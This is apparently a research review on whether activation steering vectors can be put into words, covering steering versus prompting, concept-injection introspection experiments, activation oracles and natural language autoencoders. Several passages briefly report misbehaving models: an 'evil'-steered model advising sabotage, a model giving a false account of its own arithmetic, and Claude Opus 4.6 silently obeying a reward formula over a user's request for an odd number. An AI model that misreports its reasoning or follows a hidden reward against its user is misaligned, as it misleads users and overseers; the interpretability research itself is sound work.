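Prompting with examples of short answers produced likely answers 52 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for prompting with examples of likely answers. So a prompt can do much better than 28 percent, and a describer that wrote "gives short answers" would have captured a good part of the behaviour, though not all of it. The trained word for "short" produced likely answers 72 percent of the time, even though it made fewer answers short than the few-shot prompt did (74 percent against 92 percent). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that joint training let the words pick up part of the meaning of "likely" from answers that were both short and likely.

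They report no result for a plain written instruction, and examples are a poor substitute for one. In their separate test with ten examples in the prompt, Gemma closed 46 percent of the gap on average over five of the seven concepts, Gemini-2.5-Flash 96 percent and Gemini-2.5-Pro 86 percent. On the wrong-answers concept, even Gemini-2.5-Pro closed only 40 percent, although a single written instruction had produced the training answers for that concept. A failure with five examples is therefore weak evidence that a written instruction would also fail.

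A plain instruction for "likely" might still fail. A person can easily understand "Write an answer that Gemini would find more probable than your usual one", but neither the person nor Gemma has access to Gemini's probabilities while writing. Even perfect wording would not remove this limit on ability.

Length control is a simpler case. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* tested an older Gemma model with instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 400-600 words." The model never met the limits on the test questions. When the researchers replaced only the word "ensure" with a trained word, many more replies met them. A word count is about as easy to describe as a target can be, and the instruction already stated it. Training the new word made the model better at following that instruction.

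#### Reasoning habits that resist instructions

Some habits of reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, have a similar reputation. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, distinguish behaviours that a prompt can switch on and off, such as an output format, from those that arise spontaneously and resist prompting. Their main example of the second kind is reflection, where a model stops to check or reconsider its work, often with a word such as "wait" or "verify", and often more than it needs to.

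One study compared instructions with steering on 500 mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The steering vector came from the difference between the model's activations at the start of reflective paragraphs and at the start of ordinary ones. The researchers applied it with a negative strength to suppress reflection.

| Method | Reflection keywords per answer | Problems solved |
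|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39.1 | 60.8% |
| "Use less reflection" in the prompt | 24.3 | 67.2% |
| Vector derived from that prompt | 39.4 | 61.0% |
| Steering with an earlier method's vector | 10.3 | 73.4% |
| Steering with their vector | 10.7 | 78.4% |

Telling the model to reflect less removed more than a third of the keywords in Zhuang and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it does not suppress the pattern. The three-word instruction's effect was 52 percent as large as the vector's on keywords, (39.1 − 24.3) / (39.1 − 10.7), and 36 percent as large on accuracy. They acknowledge that they tried only a limited set of prompts, and the published figures do not show whether an instruction that named the words to avoid, or one that asked the model to commit to its first method, would do better or worse.

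The keyword count is a doubtful measure of reflection. In the same study, Zhuang and colleagues took 541 places where a keyword had marked a reflective step or a change of approach, and had the model rewrite each continuation ten times from the same starting text. At 93 percent of these places, the behaviour returned in fewer than eight of the ten attempts, and at more than half it never returned. Many of the keywords were therefore coincidental, and a prompt could reduce real reflection by more or less than it reduces the count.

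The last two rows of the table suggest that "reflects less" may be an incomplete description. The two vectors left almost the same number of keywords, but the model solved 5 percentage points more of the problems with one of them, so that vector must have changed something the keyword count does not measure. The vector may have several effects, or the description may be too coarse. Neither possibility particularly supports the idea that the target cannot be put into words.

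Comparisons across many behaviours do not suggest that vectors generally achieve more than prompts. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) observes that activation steering often does worse than prompting, and its method is designed to close that gap by imitating what prompts do. Benchmarks like the ones it uses favour prompting, though, because people built them from concepts that already had written descriptions. A behaviour that has no working prompt would be unlikely to appear in them.

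### The proof that no prompt reproduces a steered state

The most rigorous result concerns activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) treats a model as a function that takes a prompt and returns an activation at a chosen layer and token position. It proves that, with probability one, a steered activation has no preimage, meaning that no prompt produces it. The function is therefore not surjective, because some possible activations are never its output.

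A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it has finitely many possible prompts. Even with no limit on length, one could put all prompts in a numbered list (the set is countable). Each prompt gives one activation at a given layer and position, so the activations that prompts can produce also fit in a list. The space of all activations is continuous, and a list of points takes up no volume in it. If v is drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as the normal distribution, h + αv equals one of the listed activations with probability zero.

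However, researchers usually compute their vectors from the model's own activations rather than drawing them at random, and adding such a vector could in principle move a state exactly onto a listed point. Suppose that v is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate". Adding v at strength 1 to the activation for "Hate" then gives the activation for "Love", which a prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues rule out this case by requiring at least two texts on each side of the difference. They also assume that the texts on each side vary in length and in their tokens.

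For the remaining cases they adapt a proof by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, who showed that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last token. Write Θ for all the model's weights, s for the prompt that the experimenter steers, and s′ for some other prompt that might reproduce the result. With the strength set to 1, the squared distance between the two states is

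g(Θ) = ‖h(s′) − (h(s) + v)‖²

All three terms on the right depend on Θ, including v, because v is an average of the model's activations. The two states match exactly when g(Θ) = 0.

The operations in a standard transformer are smooth enough that g is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A single setting of the weights with g above zero rules out the first case, and Mishra and colleagues construct one for each way in which two prompts can differ. Since developers start training from random weights, the weights have zero probability of starting where g is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown that a finite number of gradient descent steps does not move the weights onto such a set. This argument covers one pair of prompts, but there are only countably many pairs,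 and countably many events of probability zero have a combined probability of zero, so almost surely no prompt matches.

An experimenter could still deliberately choose v so that h(s) + v equals the activation of another prompt at one position. Mishra and colleagues show that the states then almost surely diverge at the next token. To reproduce a steered reply exactly, a prompt would need to match the steered activations at every position.

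#### The inversion experiments

They also looked for matching prompts on real models. Their main tool was SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. Because the activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, SipIt can recover the prompt one token at a time. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, keeps the one whose activation matches, then does the same for the second token with the first one fixed. This takes at most one pass through the vocabulary per position, instead of a search through all possible prompts.

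Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, because the search takes a lot of compute. They used ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, one for refusal and one for an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token produced an activation close to the steered one.

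They then accepted the nearest token at each position, even though it did not match, and in most cases this recovered the original prompt. For example, when they steered a model towards the evil persona and asked it how to get ahead in a career, it recommended sabotaging other people. The nearest tokens reproduced the question word for word, and the unsteered model answered it with ordinary advice about setting goals. Even at high steering strengths, the steered states did not move closer to the states of some other prompt.

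This is a limited test of description, because SipIt searches only for prompts of the same length as the original. Placing a description before the question makes the prompt longer, so the search excludes the prompts that a plug-in test would use. The failure at the first token is also limited evidence, because the model has read only one token at that position. The experiment therefore compared the steered state with one natural activation per vocabulary token, and none of these could have come from an instruction of several words.

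Another experiment did not depend on prompt length. Mishra and colleagues put a steered reply into the prompt and told one of the models to copy it. The model reproduced the text verbatim, but its activations at those positions still did not match the steered ones. This supports their theorem, as they say, and it also shows that a mismatch between internal states does not imply a difference in behaviour.

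### Why an unreachable state can still have a description

The theorem does not depend on the size of v. If an experimenter multiplied a vector by one billionth, the model's replies would almost certainly be the same as without steering, but the steered states would still have no exact preimage. Since the theorem applies equally to vectors that transform a model's behaviour and vectors that have no effect on it, it is not evidence that a particular behaviour cannot be put into words.

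The injectivity theorem creates the same difficulty for ordinary prompts. Any two different prompts, such as "Keep your answer short" and "Answer briefly", almost surely produce different activations. If an adequate description had to reproduce the exact activations, no instruction could be a paraphrase of another. People who write prompts only require the replies to be the same in the respects they care about.

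Exact equality is also unreliable on a real computer. Mishra and colleagues note that running several inputs in a batch can slightly change a model's activations, so even the right prompt does not always reproduce its own states exactly. When they ran SipIt in batches, they had to count a near match as a match. Rounding also matters, because the proofs assume exact real numbers and computers store rounded ones. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) tested LLaMA-3 and Qwen models and found no two prompts with identical last-token states at full precision or after rounding to 8 bits. At 4 bits, a modest number of prompts did share a state, mostly in the deeper layers. Mishra and colleagues' theorem does not cover rounding, although their experiments gave similar results on a 4-bit version of one model.

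Matching a model's behaviour is a weaker requirement than matching its activation exactly. If a model always picks its most probable next token, a small enough change to the activation doesn't alter the choice, unless two tokens were exactly tied for most probable. Each reply therefore corresponds to a region of activation space. The theorem shows that no prompt produces one particular activation in that region, but many prompts could still produce others in it.

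Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes a model's activations by taking one reply and subtracting the activations without the steering prompt from the activations with it. A prompt that asked for sycophancy changed the activations strongly at some tokens of the reply and barely at others, and the pattern was similar for other traits and models. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token. A correct description used as a prompt is therefore likely to change the activations quite differently from the vector it describes, even if a reader could not tell their replies apart.

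Heyman and Vandeputte trained some of their own interventions to match a prompt's activations and others only to make the prompted replies probable. For some traits, the second kind worked better. If an intervention can reproduce a prompt's behaviour better when it isn't trained to match the prompt's activations, a description of a steering vector should not have to reproduce the vector's activations either.

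A stronger theorem could bear on whether a steering vector can be described in words, but it would have to show that every prompt's activations differ from the steered ones by at least some minimum amount, and that this amount is large enough to change the model's replies. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work.

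## Weak describers: the steered model asked about itself

A description can also fail because the describer is weak. Concept injection is the cleanest way to study this because the injected concepts are ordinary words, such as "bread" or "justice", that are easy to name. If a model cannot name one, the problem must be the describer or the injection, since the vector may represent the word badly or the experimenter may have added it too weakly or too strongly.

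In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) first checked their vectors with ordinary steering. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B began to talk about cats unprompted when steered with a vector for cats. They then injected their vectors while the model processed an earlier part of a conversation, and had it pick the injected concept from a list of nine. They read its choice from a layer near the end. With the prompt that worked best overall, the model was right almost every time for "programming" and 89 percent of the time for "death", but it never picked "cats" when that was the injected concept. The cats vector can be described in one word and had worked in ordinary steering, so the describer most likely caused the failure.

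### Concept injection on Claude models

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic developed the protocol in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and applied it to Claude models from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. The prompt tells the model beforehand that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations. To build a vector for each of 50 random words, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" and the word, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. He added each vector to the model's activations from just before the question about injected thoughts until the end of the reply.

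Another Claude model judged the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning that concept. Without the last condition, a model could succeed by writing an out-of-place sentence about the ocean and inferring from it that the concept had been injected. An outside reader could make the same inference, so such a reply would not show that the model had any special access to its own state.

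Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials with an injection at strength 2, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The other models mostly did worse, and some older ones tended not to take part.

In the failed trials, the model usually reported nothing at low strengths and lost coherence at high ones. It missed some concepts at strengths high enough for it to notice others. Sometimes it denied the injection in words that the injection had plainly influenced, as when it reported no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection was in later layers, it sometimes denied it, wrote the word "amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

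Lindsey also injected vectors with no known meaning. Random vectors needed to be much larger than the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors with their signs reversed triggered reports about as often as the originals. In both cases the model named words such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no pattern he could see, and he suspects the model made them up. So neither a confident answer nor a wrong one from the steered model proves whether the vector has a description.

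### What changes the report when the vector stays the same

If the describer is the problem, changing the prompt should change the success rate for the same vector. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this with 24 versions of their prompt. They added the vector only while the model processed a first exchange and switched it off before asking about the vector, so anything the model could report had to come from its stored computations for that earlier text, which later tokens can read. They then measured the probability the model gave to "yes" after the words "The answer is".

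With a bare question, that probability was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. When the prompt also contained a document that explained how a model could read its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability was 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one. The document therefore raised the rate of correct detection by 39.6 points and the false positive rate by 0.6 points. With that wording of the question, documents of the same length about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less.

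When the question only asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, without mentioning activations, the model did well with no document and best with meaningless filler text. On Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection made detection worse instead of better. Balanced accuracy was 75.2 percent without a document and 37.9 percent with it. This measure averages the share of injections the model detects and the share of ordinary trials it correctly passes, so guessing would give 50 percent. A prompt that improves one model's reports can worsen another's, so a negative result with a single prompt is weak evidence that a model can't report an injection.

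Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the intermediate layers. The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64, and after an injection its probability neared 100 percent between layers 58 and 62. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept was injected followed a similar path. The model's intermediate layers therefore contained reportable information that was missing from its answer, which is a failure of the describer.

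#### Naming and willingness to report

A model that fails the test may be unable to name the concept, or it may be able to name it but not report an injection. To separate these cases in Gemma-3-27B, Uzay Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and had the model finish the sentence. On a sample of 100 concepts, the model reported an injection in 39.5 percent of trials without this opening, and named the concept in 57.7 percent of trials with it. So in some of the ordinary test's failures, the model answered "no" when it could have named the concept.

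They traced much of this to features in the later layers that push the model towards "no" by default and that an injection normally suppresses. When they reset these features to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent, while naming with the started sentence fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. Detection also worked best when they injected in the middle of the model, while naming kept improving as they injected closer to the end.

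Training a model to act as an assistant may be part of why it answers "no". Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and the share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent. False positives rose from zero to 7.3 percent. They attribute these increases to models learning to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests. But the same training also seems to make honest reporting possible. Before it, Gemma claimed an injection in about 42 percent of trials, whether or not there was one.

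They also trained a single vector, added to the model permanently, to make it report other vectors correctly. On 100 concepts that were not in the training set, the model detected the injected concept 74.7 percentage points more often, and both detected and correctly named it 54.7 points more often, with no false positives. The trained vector also helped when they injected concepts in layers after its own. They take this to mean that the vector mainly brings out an ability Gemma already had.

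### Training the model to report

Fine-tuning changes the describer more thoroughly. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models on 500 concepts. In half of the training examples, the model had to identify an injected concept. The others contained a random vector, no vector, or a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of injections, up from 7.9 percent before training, and named 71.2 percent of the concepts. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3 percent and named 29.1 percent. No model produced a false positive.

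They give a reason why training should work. Suppose that a model's activations vary from prompt to prompt according to a normal distribution with covariance Σ, and that v is added at strength α. The best possible detector then has a signal-to-noise ratio of

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

The ratio grows with α, and it is larger when v points in a direction along which activations rarely vary, because ordinary prompts then don't produce activations that resemble the injection. A model can learn to detect injections this way, since it takes only simple arithmetic on the activations. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was near zero below strength 1 and exceeded 90 percent at strength 2, which is consistent with the formula.

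But the detector looks for particular directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts by other methods, gave them all the same average length as the training vectors, and tested the trained Gemma on them:

| Method of building the vector | Cosine similarity to the training method | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (training method) | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
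| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

The model almost never detected vectors far from the training vectors, even when they were built to represent the same words. Some of these vectors may represent their words poorly, in which case reporting nothing would not be much of a mistake. But the 71.2 percent success rate is for vectors similar to the training vectors, and unlabelled vectors found by optimisation need not lie near a set of vectors built from nouns.

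Training also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 73.9 to 51.1 percent, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.8 to 13.0 percent. Applying the learned change at nine-tenths strength recovered part of the loss. If an experimenter uses a model altered this much to describe a steering vector, the vector may affect it differently than it affects the original. The trained models were in fact easier to steer towards wrong answers than the untrained ones.

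### Injections that make "yes" more likely

A model that answers "yes" after an injection may have detected it, or the injection may have made "yes" a likelier answer to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, examined this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and calculated how far an injection moved the answer:

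Δ = [logit(yes) − logit(no)] with the injection − [logit(yes) − logit(no)] without it

Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, Δ for the question about injected thoughts was almost identical to Δ for questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment (correlation 0.999). In the setting where detection looked best, with an adjusted accuracy of 97.3 percent, Δ was 3.19 for the injection question and 3.22 for the factual ones. By the same measure, the model would also have come to accept that people can breathe underwater. Without an injection, the model preferred "no" by 3.96, so a shift of 3.19 would usually leave "no" as its answer.

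This undermines any claim that the 8B model's yes-or-no answers show it detects injections, but it does not directly apply to larger models. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions while injecting concepts, and it did not answer "yes" more often at the strengths that gave successful reports. He also invited the model to discuss any concept of its choice if it noticed nothing, so that it could talk about the injected concept without claiming detection. It still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 points on questions with obvious answers. On questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 points, and in several conditions it was larger than the shift on the question about injections.

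Under stricter controls, the evidence that models detect injections is mixed. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They added control questions that closely resembled the real one but whose correct answer was no. At one setting, Qwen said in 29 percent of its coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection into another model as often as one into itself. The true report clearly outnumbered all of these false ones only at some layers, and Lederman and Mahowald base their case for real detection on those layers.

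#### Tests that a shift towards "yes" cannot pass

Hahami and colleagues designed two tasks in which a general preference for "yes" doesn't help. In the first, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They then swapped the strengths and asked again to cancel any preference for the first or second sentence. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly up to 83 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). In the second task, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The model was right up to 88 percent of the time (chance is 10 percent). Both results came from injections in the first few layers, and accuracy fell to chance for injections in later layers.

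So even a small model that fails the yes-or-no test has some usable information about what happened to its activations. But these tasks only test whether the model can locate the disturbance and judge its size. A model could pass them without being able to describe what the vector represents.

Training improves these skills too, though less than it may seem. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) taught Llama models to find the altered sentence. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6 percent, which is chance, to 60.6 percent after training with concept vectors, but only to 14.9 percent after training with random noise. They write that the skill carried over to comparing strengths, where accuracy rose from 30.2 to 52.2 percent. Chance on that task is 50 percent, so on average the trained model did little better than guessing, although it reached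 100 percent at its best settings.

### Where the name comes from

Lederman and Mahowald argue that large models can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. Their strongest evidence is the wrong answers. In the 4,733 cases where Qwen claimed an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. When simply asked to name a word, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97 percent. If the detection mechanism passed on any information about the injected concept, wrong guesses should at least be related to it, such as "metal" for "silver". Instead, the models seemed to fall back on common, concrete and pleasant words.

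They explain the correct answers by ordinary steering. A vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", so a model talking about an injected thought may eventually write the word. Two experiments on Qwen fit this account. When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct answers also came later than wrong ones, about 43 words into a reply when the injection was at layer 35, while "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words.

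Lindsey anticipated this problem with an example in which an experimenter stimulates a model to say "love". If the model begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love", it has given the right answer without having recognised its own state beforehand. A study of whether models introspect must exclude such cases, but a study that aims to describe a vector can accept them, because the plug-in test does not distinguish between a description the model reached by introspection and one the vector made the model say.

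But this push helps a model describe only some vectors. A vector that makes a model write about weddings pushes it toward the same words that correctly describe the vector, but one that makes a model answer in one sentence shortens the reply without favouring the phrase "answers in one sentence". Nearly all concept-injection studies use nouns, which are the easy case, so their success rates probably overstate how well a steered model would describe a vector for a style or a habit.

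Other evidence suggests that the push does not explain everything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues turned the vector off before asking the question, yet the model's choices among the nine concepts carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the right one. Perfect accuracy would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and guessing would give none. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may leave traces in the stored computations that make a concept more probable without the model recognising that anyone injected it.

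Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, compared naming and pushing directly in six models that accept images as well as text. They showed each model a blank grey image and injected a concept. In one condition, the prompt explained injected thoughts and asked the model to report any, and in the other it asked for the first word that came to mind. They counted exact matches:

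| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | Gave the concept as its first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The sixth model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, did not follow the second prompt. Asking Gemma about its thoughts brought out the concept almost ten times as often as steering alone, which the account based on pushing does not easily explain. In the other four models, the question brought out the concept less often. Qwen3-VL-8B fits Lederman and Mahowald's description of frequent detection with hardly any correct names. An experimenter who relied on the direct question would have concluded that Qwen3.5-4B could say nothing about its vectors, but a plainer question recovered the exact word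 for one in five.

Gemma's score also depends on context. Under a slightly looser match, it fell from 34.7 to 2.7 percent when the image showed an unrelated object, with the same vectors at the same strength.

### Directions that a model cannot report

A better prompt or some training might fix all the failures described so far. A deeper version of the explanation is that a model can report only some of its internal directions, and no question would get it to describe the others.

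The differences between concepts are consistent with this. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave Gemma five tries at each of 150 concepts, and it succeeded in 32.1 percent of the attempts. If every concept had had that same chance, Gemma would have named about 86 percent of them at least once. It named only 47 percent, so it names some concepts fairly reliably and repeatedly misses others. Macar and colleagues predicted 44 percent of the variation in detection rates between 500 concepts from the concept vectors alone. They also found that vectors that more strongly and directly promote their own name as the next token tended to lie further along the direction that separates the concepts Gemma detects from those it misses.

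Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested arbitrary directions with a method borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity. They chose a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and had the model read short descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour. They labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to how far its activation lay along the direction. After seeing many labelled sentences, the model had to predict the label for a new one without being told what the labels meant.

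The model learned fastest on the direction that best separates moral from immoral sentences. It also did fairly well on principal components (directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them), but worse on those with less variation. In all cases it fell well short of an ideal observer with full access to the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions a model can report span far fewer dimensions than its activations.

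A lack of vocabulary cannot explain these failures, since the model only had to answer 0 or 1. However, the design has a weakness: each sentence determines the activation and therefore the label, so the model could learn to predict some labels from what the sentences say, without reading its own activations. For example, it could easily learn that immoral sentences get a 1. That would make the successes less impressive, but it would not cast doubt on the poor results on obscure directions.

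#### The J-space

A larger study, from Anthropic, looks for the reportable directions themselves. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a theory in neuroscience on which only a small part of the brain's activity enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. To find something similar in Claude models, they calculate how a small change to an activation affects what the model will say. For each layer ℓ they take the average

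J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that describes how h_final,t′ changes when h_ℓ,t changes slightly. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to a single context. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix W_U that the model uses to score tokens, gives a list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens. It extends the logit lens, which skips J_ℓ and often gives nonsense in earlier layers.

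Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction under this lens. The J-space consists of the activations formed by adding a few of these directions with positive weights. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it contains what the model can report, hold in mind on request and use in multi-step reasoning. Most of the model's features lie outside it. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input but struggled with more complex reasoning.

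If they are right, a steering vector could lie mostly outside the J-space and change the model's behaviour without giving the model anything it can report. That would explain some failures of self-report without assuming anything about language. But the lens is only a rough guide to which vectors these are. Apart from some extensions, it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so a vector that takes a phrase to describe may look unreportable when it isn't. The lens also describes the average effect of small changes, while steering often makes large ones.

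#### Unreportable and indescribable

A vector outside the J-space still changes the model's replies, which anyone can read. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One mechanism it used responds when a sum is near 92. When researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described steps it had not taken. The model could not report the mechanism, but people described it clearly in words after studying the model's activations.

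The claim that a model cannot report a vector concerns one describer, with its training, its prompt and its access to its own activations. The claim that no words exist concerns every possible text, whoever writes it. The evidence for the first can be strong, while it supports the second only in proportion to how good the describer is. Suppose a describer names a share p of known concepts, and treat an unknown vector as similar to those. If the vector has an adequate description, the describer fails with probability 1 − p, and if it has none, the describer always fails. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that no description exists by

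1 / (1 − p)

For Opus 4.1, with p at about 0.2, the factor is 1.25, so a failure barely changes the odds that a description exists. For the best model that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained, with p at 0.71, the factor is about 3.5. That is too high if the vector is unlike the ones in training, because the describer would then probably have failed whether or not a description existed.

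## Weak describers: models trained to read activations

An activation reader has two advantages over a steered model that describes itself. It is trained for the task, and the steering vector enters at only a few tokens of its prompt instead of acting on every word it writes. But the training also affects which concepts the reader misses and which it makes up.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of a model, fine-tuned with LoRA to answer questions about the original model's activations. The experimenter adds the vectors to the copy's own activations at the placeholder tokens. This setup is close to concept injection, except that the copy has been trained for the task. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples.

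Some of these examples use activations from conversations in which a system prompt gave the model a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The oracle has to answer questions about the trait, such as what the assistant's tone is. Other examples turn ordinary classification tasks into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle receives the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict the tokens before or after them. These last examples need no labels, so researchers can make as many as they like from any text.

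All of these activations come from a model reading text, unlike steering vectors. Karvonen and colleagues also tried training on SAE directions, which are more like steering vectors, but the results were mixed and they left those directions out.

One test of the oracles used models fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it. The word did not appear in the text that the model read, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. When asked one direct question, an oracle for Gemma-2-9B named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This is a large improvement, but still a low success rate for words as simple as "moon" and "gold".

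### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA needs no questions or labelled answers. Its two halves, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt the verbalizer to describe an activation h. They rescale h to a fixed length and replace the embedding of a special token in the prompt with it. The verbalizer then writes up to a few hundred tokens.

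The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the text, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h. Training tries to reduce the average squared error

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

To report how well this works, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

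An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so reconstructions from their texts left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

Training two plain copies was unstable because the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text leading up to each activation, then fine-tuned both halves on these summaries. This warm start brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verbalizer to write texts from which the reconstructor could rebuild h accurately, while the reconstructor learned from the same texts by ordinary regression.

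This objective does not require the text to be true or even meaningful, so the two halves could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the texts' meaning. Good reconstruction still does not guarantee that the texts are true.

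An NLA is given no question that could hint at an answer, whereas an oracle is. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording the question shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. One oracle, reading a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. The drawback of an NLA is that the experimenter cannot ask about a particular property and learns about it only if the text mentions it.

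### Steering with an edited explanation

The reconstructor turns text into an activation, so it can also turn a change of wording into a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The NLA's text for the end of that line suggested that the model was already planning to end the next one with "rabbit". They edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then took the difference Δ between the two results and added it at that one token:

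h' = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was high enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A vector built from the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment is less open to this objection. Its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's text at the end of the formula to describe a penalty instead, and averaged the resulting vector over five texts. Adding that vector at the same token made the model give odd numbers much more often, and more often than adding a random vector did. Because an edit about reward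 and penalty changed which kind of number the model chose, the text seems to have captured something the model was using.

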